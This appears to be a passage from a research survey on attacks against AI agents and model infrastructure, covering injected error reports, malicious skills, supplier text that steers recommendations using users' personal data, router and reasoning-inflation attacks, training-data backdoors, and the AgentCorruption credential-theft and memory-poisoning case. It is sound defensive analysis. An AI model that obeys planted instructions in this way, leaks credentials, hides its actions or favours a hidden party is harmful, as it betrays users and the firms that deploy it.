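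Tenet Security found 2,388 organisations with keys that would accept false reports, but an attack on any of them would also need a developer there who used an agent connected to Sentry. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, agents at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code, which came from a package that Tenet controlled. This is stronger evidence because it shows that an outsider could run code inside real companies. The tests did not involve theft, and neither Tenet's summary nor the news coverage describes criminals using the method. The accounts also don't make clear how many attempts the 85 per cent figure is based on.

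Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its cause, which it called "technically not defensible", according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. It added a filter for one string, which an attacker could presumably avoid by changing the wording. Sentry's position has some merit, because the service has to accept reports from strangers' browsers and an error message can legitimately contain almost any text. It could still mark more clearly which parts of a report came from outside.

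The same problem can arise with tools that only read local files. *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (AWS, 2025) describes how standard file-searching commands could bring hostile instructions into the context of AWS's coding assistants. The assistants could run some of these commands without asking the user, and invisible characters could hide the instructions from anyone who opened the file.

### Skills and instruction files

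An agent loads a skill in stages. It reads the skill's name and summary when a session starts, loads the full instructions when a request matches the summary, and runs the skill's scripts if the instructions call for them. Unlike a tool on a remote server, a skill usually runs on the user's computer with all the user's permissions.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, examined 98,380 skills from two public registries in January 2026. They searched for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in a sealed environment with fake passwords and keys, and watched for attempts to steal these credentials or contact undocumented addresses. They reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious.

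The 157 malicious skills are about one in 630, but the true number is probably higher because the researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and they stopped each test after 60 seconds. More than half of the malicious skills came from one actor who imitated well-known brands. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

Some of the skills had an attack hidden in their code. One, labelled as a calculator, gave a remote attacker control of the computer. In others, the attack was in the instructions, which might tell the agent to ignore safety rules or conceal what it was doing. Attackers tended to specialise in one approach or the other.

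Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, collected 703 malicious skills from public sources. In 86 per cent of them, the instructions listed a trustworthy-sounding program as a prerequisite so that the agent would download and run it. The researchers report almost no prompt injection in this collection, yet they also use a false prerequisite as their example of prompt injection in a skill. By that example, most of the collected skills relied on persuading an agent.

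Scanners help, but their scores depend heavily on which malicious skills are used to test them. Guo and colleagues generated another 3,214 malicious skills, each of which carried out its attack in a sandbox. The best specialist scanner caught 98.4 per cent of attacks placed in code but did far worse on attacks placed in instructions. The detection rate of VirusTotal, a general malware service, changed by as much as 66 percentage points depending on whether the test was limited to skills found in public. The public skills were so similar that a scanner could score well on them by recognising little more than one campaign.

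Registries that scan their contents still miss malicious skills. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a scanner whose developers ran it on about 150,000 skills and confirmed 400 as malicious. Of those, 262 were in three registries that advertised security checks. None of these studies shows how many people installed the skills or lost anything through them.

Other project files can be dangerous without influencing a model. In June 2026, AWS disclosed in *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) that the software behind Amazon Q could run commands from a malicious project's configuration files if the user opened the project and marked it as trusted.

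### When the attacker is a party to the deal

A firm can remove a bad skill or disconnect a suspicious server, but hostile text is harder to deal with when it comes from a company the firm may want to do business with. If the office assistant also recommends suppliers, it has to read their offers, and any supplier could include a few lines addressed to the assistant.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with proactive agents, which offer suggestions without waiting to be asked each time. The attacker is a provider that wants the user to choose its product. It can write text attached to its own product, but it can't see the user's private information, change the public facts about any product, or give the agent new permissions.

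The provider lacks the information needed to persuade a particular user, but the agent has it. The injected text therefore gives the agent general instructions to keep the product at the centre of the comparison, connect it to what the agent has learned about the user, and offer help with the next steps. The agent fills in the personal details, which the provider never receives.

The tests used 144 decision tasks, each with three products. GPT-5 was the assistant, and six language models each simulated the user in turn. The table shows how often the simulated user chose the provider's product, averaged across the six models.

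| Agent environment | Neutral product text | Injected product text | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% | 77.4 |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% | 47.0 |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% | 33.7 |

Telling the agent to use personal information had the largest effect. With GPT-5 also playing the user in PARE, the simulated user chose the product 12 per cent of the time with neutral text and 44 per cent when the injection only made the agent focus on the product. Adding the instruction to use personal information raised the rate to 80 per cent, while adding offers of help instead lowered it from 44 to 34 per cent. In a separate test, simulated users rejected every proposal that matched the product to the wrong requirements, however long the proposal was.

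The attack seems to work by giving users true and relevant reasons, but only for one product. The agent stays within its permissions and does not have to lie, so filters that look for forbidden actions would have little to detect. The user still makes the final choice, but no longer gets a fair comparison of the options from the agent. The injected text increased sales even when the product was worse on quality and cost, though less often than when it was competitive.

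The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because models played the users and every product met the user's basic requirements. In PARE, the agent almost never connected the product to the user's needs when the text was neutral, so the test compared a plain recommendation with a tailored one. ProPerSim's agent already used personal information without any injection, and its gain was less than half as large as PARE's. An honest agent that tailored its advice on all three products might have been a fairer comparison.

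The researchers also ran 25 longer conversations in which the provider wanted the user to make a commitment, such as taking on unpaid work. Users fully agreed in six conversations with the injection, compared with two without it. The agent materially supported the provider's goal in 23 conversations, up from eight, so it often promoted the goal even when the user did not fully agree.

### What signing and version pinning can fix

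Software companies have dealt with malicious components for years. A digital signature lets a customer check who published a file and whether anyone has altered it since. Version pinning keeps a program on the exact version someone has reviewed, usually by comparing a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file. Invariant Labs recommends pinning MCP servers and their tool descriptions this way.

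| Case | What a signature does | What pinning does |
|---|---|---|
| Description hostile from the start | Identifies the publisher | Keeps the hostile version in place |
| Description changed after approval | Exposes changes by an outsider, but not by the publisher | Blocks the change until someone reviews it |
| Honest tool returns hostile text | Can confirm which service sent the text | Nothing, because the text is new each time |
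| Hostile skill | Identifies the publisher | Stops later edits, but not changes to programs the skill downloads |

The Amazon Q incident shows the limits of signing and pinning. A signature on version 1.84.0 would have been genuine, because AWS's own process released it. Customers who had pinned an earlier version would have avoided the malicious code, but anyone who pinned 1.84.0 would have kept it after AWS released a fix. Pinning therefore depends on reviewing the version first, and the reviewer has to read the instructions as carefully as the code.

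A remote MCP server is harder to pin than a file. The customer can check that a tool's description hasn't changed, but the program runs on someone else's computer, and its owner can change what the tool does without changing the description.

Neither method makes returned text safe, since a tool like Sentry's is meant to return something the developer hasn't seen before. If Sentry signed every report, a false one would still have a valid signature, because Sentry did send it. The Model Context Protocol specification advises applications to validate results and lets a server declare the structure those results should have. Checking that structure can catch a missing field or a word where a number should be, but it can't catch a false repair instruction in an error message, because that field has to accept sentences.

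## Can attackers steer routers, hidden reasoning or a model's inner workings?

A false error report works because an agent reads it and acts on it, but some hidden parts of an AI system don't exchange reports. A router only picks which model will answer, and the computation inside a network passes on numbers rather than sentences. Researchers have attacked these parts too, but their experiments become more artificial the closer they get to a model's inner workings.

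### How a router chooses, and how added text changes the choice

Many services use a router to send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a router that picks a fast model or a reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needs and any stated wish, such as a request to think hard. Users may not know the router exists. Fortune (2025) reported that many assumed GPT-5 was a single model. GPT-5.1 kept a routing option, as Willison (2025) noted, although its fast model can also decide when to think.

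A common design gives each request x a score S(x) for how difficult it looks, and compares the score with a threshold τ:

- if S(x) < τ, the cheap model answers;
- if S(x) ≥ τ, the strong model answers.

The operator sets τ using sample requests, so that a chosen share of them goes to the strong model. A small classifier usually calculates the score from text that the user wrote, and it has to use much less compute than the models it chooses between.

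In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) tried to raise a router's score without changing the question. Telling the router in plain words to treat a query as complex did not work well. They then used a program that changed a short string one token at a time and kept the changes that raised the score. The string looks like nonsense, but it works in front of almost any query, so an attacker only has to find it once.

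They tested four open-source routers set to send about half of all queries to the strong model. When the attacker knew how the router worked, the added string moved between 73 and 100 per cent of the queries meant for the weak model to the strong one, depending on the router and the type of question, and no queries moved the other way. Scores on school mathematics rose from 44–50 per cent to 63–67 per cent, because the strong model was much better at it.

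Without knowing how commercial routers worked, the researchers also tried 40 of these strings on them in late 2024, using 72 open-ended questions.

| Service | Share normally sent to the stronger model | Effect of the added string | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unify | 49% | Moved 79–91% of the other queries up | 1.7 times higher |
| NotDiamond | 82% | Moved 15–21% of the other queries up | Not measured |
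| OpenRouter | 4% | 9 of the 40 strings moved every query up; the rest had no effect | More than 8 times higher when every query moved |

NotDiamond already sent most queries to the strong model, which left only about 13 questions that an attack could redirect there. A typical attack string redirected two or three of them. The Unify result is much stronger evidence that an attack can carry over to an unfamiliar router.

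The harm in these tests is financial. A customer gets an expensive model at a cheap model's price, or someone runs up a firm's bill. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) considers two other goals: sending hard questions to a weak model to worsen the answers, and sending harmful requests to a model with weaker safeguards. Degrading other people's answers is difficult because the attacker has to intercept and alter their queries. A malicious user can try to get around the safeguards using only their own queries.

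The choice of model can greatly affect safety. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o complied with about 10 per cent of 250 harmful prompts and the weaker Mixtral with 76 per cent. They also cite a news report that adding a short phrase to harmful requests made GPT-5's router send them to a less secure model. Plain wording may have worked because that router is designed to take users' stated wishes into account.

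*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) recommends routing on information the application controls, such as the account type and the task that the calling software declares. It also warns that an attacker might gradually bias a router that learns from its own traffic. Such an attack is conceivable because OpenAI continuously trains its router on signals such as users switching models, but the warning is conjecture, not an experimental result.

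In all these tests the attacker could write or alter the query. If the office assistant's router also read attachments, a supplier might influence it through an invoice, but Shafran and colleagues leave indirect attacks to future work. Attackers can also influence models that filter text or judge another model's work, because those models may read text the attacker wrote.

### Making a model reason for too long

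Providers charge for a model's hidden reasoning, even when customers can't read it. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, found a way for a stranger to make it much longer:

1. The attacker puts a decoy problem in a web page or file, along with a plausible reason for solving it.
2. A user asks an ordinary question, and the application retrieves the page.
3. The model works through the decoy in its hidden reasoning.
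4. It then answers the user's question, with little or no sign of the decoy in the reply.

The hardest decoys did not use the most reasoning tokens. Across three models, a Sudoku puzzle took an average of 21,080, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a puzzle with many small, checkable steps leads a model to keep checking its work and backtracking. Models can also overthink without an attacker. *Inducing Overthink* (2026), which presents a later attack of this kind, cites research in which models given a question with a missing premise tended to reason in circles instead of declining to answer.

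The main tests used a step-by-step planning calculation as the decoy, in a general version that could be inserted into any page. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens per question.

| Model | Current facts: normal | Current facts: attacked | Short passages: normal | Short passages: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 570 | 7,150 (13×) | 160 | 7,440 (46×) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 | 5,820 (13×) | 160 | 6,120 (39×) |
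| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 | 3,190 (6×) | 220 | 4,450 (20×) |
| GPT-5 | 560 | 3,610 (6×) | 150 | 2,940 (20×) |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 | 1,710 (5×) | 140 | 2,870 (20×) |

The 46-fold increase is so large mainly because o1 needed little reasoning for the short passages. The absolute increase is a better guide to the cost. Across five sets of questions, the decoy added roughly 6,400 to 7,300 tokens to o1's reasoning. At the price Kumar and colleagues give for GPT-5.5 Pro, $270 per million output tokens, 7,000 extra tokens would cost about $1.89. If users pay a flat subscription, the company running the application pays this for every question that retrieves the page.

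Accuracy stayed within about five percentage points of normal on these two sets of questions but was less stable elsewhere. On murder mysteries that needed several steps of reasoning, Claude 3.7's accuracy fell from 80 to 66 per cent, or about seven fewer correct answers out of 50. A stronger attack, tuned and written to fit the page, raised GPT-5's reasoning from 560 to about 15,500 tokens, but some replies then showed signs of the decoy.

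The attack was easier to notice in coding agents. When the researchers planted the decoy in a skill file, reasoning tokens rose 4.3-fold in Codex, 2.8-fold in Claude Code and 12.7-fold in OpenCode, an open-source agent. All the finished programs still passed their tests. But Codex produced over 7,000 extra tokens of ordinary output, compared with about 600 extra reasoning tokens, and Claude Code showed a similar pattern. The agents were creating extra files to solve the decoy, which a developer could have seen.

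Newer models have not become more resistant. Under attack, Claude Fable 5 used 3,900 reasoning tokens, more than twice as many as Claude 3.7. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-5 both used about 560 tokens on current facts without the attack, but with it o3-mini used 2,180 and GPT-5 used 3,610. A general tendency of newer models to reason for longer doesn't explain that difference.

*Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) extends the attack to robots controlled by models that process both images and text. The text in the robot's surroundings had to appear to call for more reasoning, because arbitrary text did not reliably slow the robot down.

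These attacks influence how long a model reasons and partly what it reasons about, but they are designed not to change its conclusion. Ye and colleagues' experiment on role confusion comes closer to steering a decision, because a passage that imitated the model's own reasoning made it much more likely to leak data. The attacker still had no direct access to the model's reasoning and only added text that resembled it.

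### When one user's input affects another user's answer

A decoy affects only requests that retrieve it. In some models, one person's input can affect how the network processes a completely separate request.

This can happen in a mixture-of-experts model, which has layers containing groups of smaller networks called experts. At each of these layers, a gating function selects a few experts to process each token, so the model needs less computation than if it used them all. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion for each token. Shafran and colleagues compare this to a router inside a single model. An expert only performs calculations on the numbers it receives and, unlike an agent, has no instructions or tools.

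Providers often process several users' requests together in a batch. To spread the work evenly, some models limit how many tokens each expert can take from a batch:

capacity = k × C × (tokens in the batch) ÷ n

Here n is the number of experts, k is the number assigned to each token, and C allows for some imbalance. Once an expert is full, the model may drop further tokens meant for it, so they pass to the next layer without that expert's processing. An attacker who fills an expert can therefore change another user's result.

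*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) demonstrated this on Mixtral with a batch of eight inputs, seven of them the attacker's. The victim asked for the sum of 1 and 1. The researchers repeatedly made random changes to the attacker's inputs and kept those that made the right answer less likely. After 60 rounds, the attacker's tokens had filled one expert, and the model's most likely answer had changed from 2 to 1.

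The attack required several conditions:

- The model had to limit each expert's capacity, and the limit had to be tight. Mixtral has no such limit by default, so the researchers added one of 38 tokens in a batch of 96. The attack failed when they raised the limit to half the batch.
- The attacker's inputs always had to share a batch with the victim's.
- The attacker controlled the order of the batch and put the victim last.
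- The attacker could see the model's numerical scores for possible next tokens.

Randomizing the batch order stopped the attack. The researchers call their set-up a toy experiment, and the result is evidence of a design flaw rather than of a practical threat.

In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) used a related flaw to read another user's message. In the design they studied, each expert selects the tokens it scores highest, up to its limit. If two tokens have equal scores and only one place is left, their order in the batch decides which one gets it. The attacker guesses the next token in the victim's message, arranges for the guess to compete with the real token for the last place, and sends the batch twice with the order reversed. If the guess is correct, the scores are tied and the outcome changes with the order. The attacker then moves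 on to the next token.

The attack recovered 996 of 1,000 secret messages, averaging about 100 queries to the target model per token. But each message was a single common English word, spelled out in lower-case letters. The researchers also used only the first two layers of Mixtral, changed its routing, and rounded some values to make ties more likely. The attacker had a copy of the model and controlled the contents of each batch.

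The calculations on the attacker's own copy are another obstacle. With eight experts in each of two layers, a token has 65,536 (2¹⁶) possible routes, and each extra layer multiplies that number by 256. Yona and colleagues considered the attack infeasible against real systems at the time but expected later work to make it more efficient.

Customers can interfere with each other more easily through the software around a model. *Cooldown Landmines* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied LiteLLM, a gateway that lets many customers share the same model servers. When a server fails, LiteLLM stops sending it requests for a few seconds, and by default this pause affects every customer who uses that server.

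The attacker is an ordinary customer who exceeds their own request limit and names a server in the rejected requests. LiteLLM then records a failure for that server without contacting it. Two such requests were enough to move another customer to a backup server. The attacker has to know the servers' internal names, which the researchers supplied in their tests.

In a second attack, the attacker stayed within their own limit but used up the servers' shared capacity. Fourteen permitted requests moved another customer's requests from servers labelled as American to ones labelled as European, which could break a firm's rules about where its data goes. The diversion could continue after the servers had recovered. Recording capacity failures separately for each customer cut wrongly diverted requests after recovery from 54 out of 60 to none. As with the AWS flaw, the fault was in ordinary code,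 and the text of the attacker's requests was harmless.

### Behaviour planted during training

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a model's weights through its training data, before anyone uses the model. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase, so normal tests can miss it. Much training data comes from public web pages, which strangers can write or edit.

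Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish.

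With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the tokens in the largest model's training data. The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered much more than their share of the data.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts an existing model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

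It is less certain that 250 documents would be enough to compromise a current product. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean data gradually weakened another backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. The largest model in the study was also small by current standards. Kimi K3, an open model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kumar and colleagues.

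A backdoor could be particularly dangerous in an agent because a stranger could supply the trigger, for example in an invoice. However, Souly and colleagues did not study backdoors that make agents take harmful actions, and more complex behaviours might take more poisoned documents to implant.

### Can an outsider take over a process inside one network?

A network may itself contain processes, such as a computation that tracks who wrote a passage. The four conditions that make a hidden part of a larger system worth attacking apply only partly to such a process.

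Outside data can reach a model's inner workings because text from a web page or an invoice goes through the same network as the user's request. Ye and colleagues found that the style of a passage could outweigh its role tag in the model's internal activations. Researchers would have to test each process separately to learn whether planted text reaches it.

The second condition is that other parts trust its output. This holds in the sense that later layers of a network calculate with the numbers they receive from earlier ones, and have no separate record of who caused them. But a network may calculate something that has little effect on its answer, so finding a process does not prove that the rest of the network relies on it.

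The processes inside one model have no separate permissions, unlike the parts of the office assistant, where the mail sender has a permission that the document reader lacks. A model's internal processes can affect the outside world only through its output, such as a request to use a tool. The model as a whole can be a confused deputy, but it makes little sense to say that one internal process has tricked another into misusing its authority.

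The fourth condition, that nobody sees the exchange, holds for users. A provider can record all the numbers in a network but may not be able to tell what they mean. This also makes it hard to tell whether a separate process exists. Developers set the boundaries between agents, but researchers have to infer any boundaries inside a network and may get them wrong.

To show that an attacker had taken over one of a model's internal processes, researchers would have to identify the process and establish what it normally does. They would then need to show that the attacker's input made the process do something the attacker chose, and that this change caused the model's behaviour. A harmful answer alone would not be enough evidence, because the input could have caused it in many other ways.

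The experiments on routers, reasoning and backdoors show real forms of influence, but they don't meet this standard because none of them isolates a process inside the network and shows that an outsider controls it. Shafran and colleagues manipulated a classifier outside the models it chose between. Kumar and colleagues measured how much text a model produced, and Souly and colleagues measured how a model behaved after a trigger.

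The mixture-of-experts attacks come closest to manipulating a hidden subprocess because experts are identifiable parts with known inputs. In one test, Hayes and colleagues filled a chosen expert to capacity, so it processed none of the six victim tokens it would otherwise have received. They controlled whether the victim could use the expert, but they did not change the expert's calculation or give it a new task.

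The success rates of attacks on teams of agents therefore can't serve as estimates for processes inside a network, because those attacks exploit messages and differences in permission that a single network doesn't have. If planted text makes the office assistant's document reader behave badly, the developer can limit which agents it can contact and what those agents may do. Individual parts of a model's computation don't have permissions that can be removed, so the developer has to restrict the whole model.

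## What has been found in products in use?

Agents that run as separate programs can each have their own permissions, but only if somebody sets them up that way. In October 2026, Zenity Labs, the research team of a company that sells security for AI agents, published an attack on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore that it called AgentCorruption. Agents on this AWS service shared one broad set of permissions by default. AgentCore also had the forged tool-request flaw, CVE-2026-18830, but AgentCorruption relied on a different weakness, which AWS doesn't accept was a vulnerability.

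### How one chat message could reach every agent

Each AgentCore agent runs in its own small virtual machine, which keeps its files and memory separate from those of other agents. The agent also has a role, AWS's term for a named set of permissions. To use another AWS service, a program in the machine requests temporary credentials for that role from a local metadata service.

Cornelißen (2026), in *AgentCorruption*, sets out how Zenity's researchers used this arrangement:

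1. An outsider opens a chat with an agent that a firm has made public, such as a customer-support bot.
2. The outsider asks the agent to query the metadata service and send the answer to an outside server. The agent can do this with a tool for web requests or with a shell.
3. The metadata service returns the credentials, as it would to any program in the machine, and the agent sends them on.
4. The outsider uses the credentials on another computer, where they still work.
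5. The default role covers all AgentCore resources in the same account and region, so the outsider can now reach the firm's other agents.

The fifth step does most of the damage. If the agent had a role of its own with narrow permissions, the same stolen credentials would expose only that agent. The default role allowed much more:

| What the default role permitted | What the researchers could do with it |
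|---|---|
| Listing log groups | Find every agent and memory store in the region |
| Reading all container images (the packaged software that agents run from) | Download other agents' source code and anything else in the package |
| Calling any agent | Use internal agents that were never meant to be public |
| Listing users, sessions and events | Read private conversations |
| Creating and deleting events | Alter conversation histories and long-term memory |
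| Fetching stored secrets | Obtain keys for the outside services that agents connect to |

Suppose the firm with the office assistant ran it on AgentCore under the default role, and also had a public chatbot for suppliers' questions in the same account and region. Even though the office assistant isn't open to the public, a supplier could have used the chatbot to read the clerk's conversations with the assistant, without sending an invoice or getting any text past the document reader.

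Temporary credentials expire within hours, so the researchers also showed how an attacker could keep access. They added entries to other agents' long-term memory instructing each agent to fetch a web address the attacker controlled before every reply and follow the instructions there. Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) adds that planted entries could keep forwarding users' later conversations to the attacker even after the firm closed the original entry point. Users would have seen what looked like the same company agent.

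An agent that keeps fetching new instructions has reached the command-and-control stage in Brodt and colleagues' scheme. AgentCorruption reached that stage with both prompts and stolen credentials, which the researchers used to plant the memory entries. The model's one mistake was disclosing those credentials, and most of what followed was a conventional cloud intrusion. Cornelißen also says that only the first step is new and that cloud teams have known the rest of the pattern for years.

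A more cautious model would therefore have blocked the public route to the credentials without securing them. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* describes how someone who already has access to the firm's AWS account, and holds one particular permission, can read the credentials of any AgentCore role without going through the model or its guardrails.

The demonstration was limited to a simple agent that the researchers had built themselves with Strands, the open-source toolkit, and they just asked it for the data. A firm's own agent might have refused, and an agent with no means of sending traffic out could not have complied. Zenity argues that "the isolation failure is at the platform level, not the tool level". That seems right about the metadata service, which any tool with outbound access could reach, but the attack would still depend on a firm giving a public agent such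 a tool.

The attack described in Zenity's post stayed within one AWS customer's account and region, although Zenity claims in the title that a single prompt collapsed "the entire cloud security model".

### What AWS changed, and what it disputes

Zenity's account of its dealings with AWS, which Cornelißen reproduces, runs from Christmas Day 2025 to the following October:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
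| 25 December 2025 | Zenity reports access to the metadata service |
| 12 January 2026 | Zenity reports the breadth of the default role |
| 14 February 2026 | AWS moves AgentCore to a stricter version of the metadata service, and all newly deployed agents start with it |
| 25 February 2026 | AWS tells Zenity that it is working on the root cause; the default role stays the same |
| 12 April 2026 | AWS closes the first report as "informative" |
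| 22 June 2026 | Zenity checks again and finds the role's permissions unchanged |
| 29 September 2026 | Zenity finds the role much narrower |
| 8 October 2026 | Zenity publishes |

The February change made the first step harder. Under the old version, one plain request to the metadata service returned an answer. The new version, IMDSv2, requires a program to obtain a session token with a different kind of request, then present it when requesting the credentials. A tool that can only fetch web addresses can't do that. An agent with a shell could in principle make both requests, so the change doesn't remove the route.

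Narrowing the role did more, because it limits what an attacker can do with stolen credentials, however they were stolen. By late September the default role could no longer call other agents, read private conversations or fetch secrets from AWS's secrets store, and AWS had tightened other permissions. Zenity knows only that the change came between its checks in June and September. The role therefore stayed broad for more than five months after Zenity reported it, and perhaps for more than eight. A new default doesn't necessarily change the roles customers already have, so a firm that set up its agents before the change has reason to inspect their roles.

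AWS told reporters that the research showed "expected and documented behavior". This claim has some merit, because metadata services are meant to give temporary credentials to the program running under a role, and AWS customers can replace a default role with their own. The attack also didn't require breaking any AWS code. But software can work as designed and still be unsafe, and AWS later removed the permissions that made the attack serious.

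The label affects whether firms hear about a flaw. CVE-2026-18830 received a severity score and an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, though it let an attacker run only the tools configured on one harness. Spcnet.it found no entry for AgentCorruption, which could expose every agent in an account and region. A firm that relies on the catalogue to decide what to fix would have received no alert about AgentCorruption.

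Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the same broad role as Zenity when it examined AgentCore's starter toolkit. The toolkit sets up a new agent with a single command, which creates a place for the agent to run, a memory store, a repository for its software and the role. Unit 42 showed how an attacker could combine the role's permissions into a full attack on other agents.

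Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore* reports that those permissions let any agent download another's software, read or poison its memory, call it directly, and run code under its code interpreter's role. Most of this matches Zenity's list. The agreement is better evidence than either report alone because the two teams approached the role differently. Unit 42 started from the toolkit's set-up, and Zenity started from a chat with a public agent.

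AWS responded to Unit 42's work by noting in its documentation that the automatically created roles are for development and testing. It now steers users away from the starter toolkit towards a newer command-line tool. Mitigant observes that firms that deployed agents without realising the roles weren't meant for production could be exposed. This would have been easy to miss, because the toolkit produced a working agent with no sign that its role could read other agents' memory.

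Unit 42 also found a weakness in AgentCore's code sandbox, which was supposed to have no outside network access. *Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026) showed that a program could still send data out through DNS tunnelling, which exploits the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. The program looks up a name that contains a piece of the data, and the lookup carries that piece to the attacker's server. BeyondTrust separately reported a bypass of the same kind, according to Spcnet.it, which gives its severity as 7.5 out of 10. A developer who trusted the sandbox's isolation might not have worried about what the role could read.

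### Three other products

In AgentCorruption, agents that looked separate shared a role. Varonis, a data-security company, found an attack it called Rogue Agent in Dialogflow CX, Google's platform for building chatbots. There, the shared part was a file of code. The attacker starts with the single edit permission that Fadilpašić reported, so the attacker would be an insider or someone who has stolen an insider's account.

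An attacker who changes a shared code file changes the behavior of every agent that uses it. This doesn't require manipulating a model through its input. A firm that lets a contractor edit one minor chatbot presumably doesn't expect that permission to also let the contractor change the chatbot that handles its customers' accounts.

ServiceNow's agents shared a team. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle IT requests and other internal work, and its Now Assist product includes agents that can read and change records. In November 2025, AppOmni, which sells security for business software, reported that instructions planted in a record could make a harmless agent recruit a more powerful one. The steps resemble those of the OMNI-LEAK experiments:

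1. Someone with few privileges writes instructions into a field of a record.
2. A colleague with more privileges asks an agent to do a routine task that involves the record.
3. The agent reads the instructions and looks for another agent that can carry them out.
4. The second agent acts with the colleague's permissions and can copy, change or send out data that the author of the text could not touch.

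AppOmni's attack on ServiceNow's Now Assist depended on default settings that put agents in the same team and made each newly published agent discoverable by the others. The attack worked even with ServiceNow's prompt injection protection switched on. ServiceNow replied that the agents were behaving as intended and clarified its documentation. AppOmni's recommended fixes, which customers must make themselves, were to require human approval for powerful agents and to split teams by duty.

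ServiceNow and AWS gave much the same answer. ServiceNow's default makes agents more useful by letting them find and call each other, and AWS's broad default role avoids errors when a developer is trying out a new agent. But customers may learn about the risk of these defaults only from a revised page of documentation.

In July 2026 the security company Manifold reported that forged clicks could steer Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Browsers let a script generate an event that resembles a mouse click. They mark whether a click came from a person or a script, but the program that receives the click has to check that mark. If an assistant treats every click as the user's own, other software in the browser can press its buttons.

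This resembles CVE-2026-18830, where ordinary code accepted a tool request without checking that the model had written it. With a forged click, the code doesn't check that the user made the click. That check matters most when a click gives consent, because a confirmation button offers no protection if a script can press it. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, groups Manifold's finding with three other attacks on agents that research teams published within ten days, including one that used poisoned memory, and argues that all four share the same underlying flaw. Their mechanisms look less alike, because a developer can fix a forged click by verifying where it came from, but a false memory may consist of text that the assistant had good reason to read.

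### What attackers are known to have done

Researchers carried out all of these attacks. Spcnet.it found no reports of anyone using AgentCorruption against a real firm, but a firm might not have noticed. An intruder with stolen credentials would have been acting under an agent's legitimate role, which the firm might have missed unless it was watching where the requests came from.

There is better evidence that people are trying to attack agents. In 2026 the security company Zscaler reported finding planted instructions on live websites. According to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), the *AI Security Report 2026* from Check Point, another security company, recorded a roughly fivefold rise in detections of indirect prompt injection between March and May, to almost 1 per cent of all the prompts the company observed.

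A figure near 1 per cent is hard to interpret without the detector's error rate. If the detector wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in 200, false alarms would make up about 0.5 per cent of traffic, roughly half of Check Point's total. A constant error rate could not explain that spring's fivefold rise in the share of prompts flagged. The cause may have been more attacks, an improved detector, new customers, or more agents reading web pages that already contained planted text. Such counts would also include security teams' tests of their own systems.

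Even a correct detection doesn't show that an attack caused harm. For harm to occur, someone has to plant the text, an agent has to read it, the model has to follow it, and the agent has to have permissions that let it do damage. The websites Zscaler found are evidence that people plant such text. Check Point's detections suggest that planted text is also reaching AI systems, but a blocked prompt doesn't show what the model would have done with it.

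Attackers also seem to be looking for ways to make their attacks last beyond a single session. SmarterArticles reports a shift from single poisoned prompts to malicious configuration files, which an agent loads and trusts across sessions. The malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed and the Amazon Q incident are stronger evidence of hostile intent than a count of flagged prompts, though neither shows that a user suffered a loss.

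Check Point's claim that AI has become a "live attack operator" is about criminals who use AI to break into ordinary systems. Its example is VoidLink, an 88,000-line framework for controlling compromised computers, which one developer built in under a week with AI assistance. This is a serious development, but it doesn't show how often attackers take over other people's agents. Readers can easily confuse the two when one report covers both.

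### How much weight a case report can bear

One working attack proves that a route exists, however many other deployments are safe. AgentCorruption proved that a chat message could expose all the agents in an account under certain conditions, but it did not show how many firms met them. Estimating that would require counting the public AgentCore agents that could send web requests, would comply with a stranger's request for credentials, and still had the default role. Tenet Security's count of organisations with usable Sentry keys is a comparable figure for a different attack, though it covers only one of that attack's conditions.

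Published cases are also a poor sample, because teams seldom report on products in which they found nothing, and researchers have good reason to concentrate on well-known platforms. Five reports about AgentCore may mean that it was unusually weak or that many researchers examined it.

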